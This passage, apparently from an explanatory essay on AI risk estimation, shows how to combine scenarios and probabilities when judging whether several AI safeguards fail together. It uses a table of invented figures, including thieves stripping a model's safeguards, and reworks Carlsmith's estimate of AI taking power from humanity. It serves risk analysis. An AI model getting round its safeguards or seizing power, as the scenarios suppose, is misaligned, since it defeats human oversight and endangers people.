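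This is a good defence of giving a probability for each step, but a weaker one for relying on the product. If a rule makes sense at 10% but not at 2%, a regulator shouldn't adopt it based on an estimate that could be either. Evidence can improve the estimates for some steps, for instance when researchers measure how often safeguards fail under a particular kind of attack.

### Putting probabilities on scenarios

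Scenarios are better for finding common causes and checking whether several safeguards would survive the same event, while probabilities are better for deciding how much to spend or which of two problems to fix first. Multiplying probabilities is adequate for failures that happen often and have a long record, provided someone has checked that they are independent.

A developer can combine the two methods by working out the chance of failure within each scenario and then weighting the scenarios by their own chances:

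P(all fail) = sum of P(scenario) × P(all fail, given that scenario)

The table does this for three safeguards over one year, with invented figures.

| Scenario | Chance | All three fail in it | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditions | 94% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| The same faulty test method approved all three | 3% | 50% | 1.5% |
| Thieves copy the model and remove its safeguards | 1% | 100% | 1.0% |
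| Something nobody has listed | 2% | 20% | 0.4% |
| Total | 100% | | 2.9% |

The scenarios must not overlap, or the developer will count some failures twice. The developer's engineers can often test how the safeguards perform within each scenario. The probability of each scenario is harder to check, so it helps to keep these probabilities in a separate column, where a critic can change them without redoing the technical work.

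The row for unlisted causes is a guess, but leaving it out would mean guessing zero. If such a cause had a 5% chance of occurring, and all three safeguards failed together in half of those cases, the total would rise to about 5%. The table also helps the developer choose between remedies. A second, independent test method might greatly reduce the 1.5%, but it would do nothing about theft.

Carlsmith's premises could be split up in the same way. He suggests that AI is less likely to take power from humanity if its abilities grow slowly. Suppose that, once his first three premises are true, fast and slow growth are equally likely. If growth is fast, the fourth premise has an 80% chance and the fifth 65%. If growth is slow, the chances are 50% and 15%. The averages are 65% and 40%, which match his figures, and multiplying them with his figures for the other premises gives his total of 5.1%.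 Multiplying within each case and then averaging the two totals gives 5.9%.

That correction is small, but the separate results differ widely, with about 10% for fast growth and 1.5% for slow growth. Early evidence about how fast AI was advancing would therefore change the estimate much more than refining the averages further.
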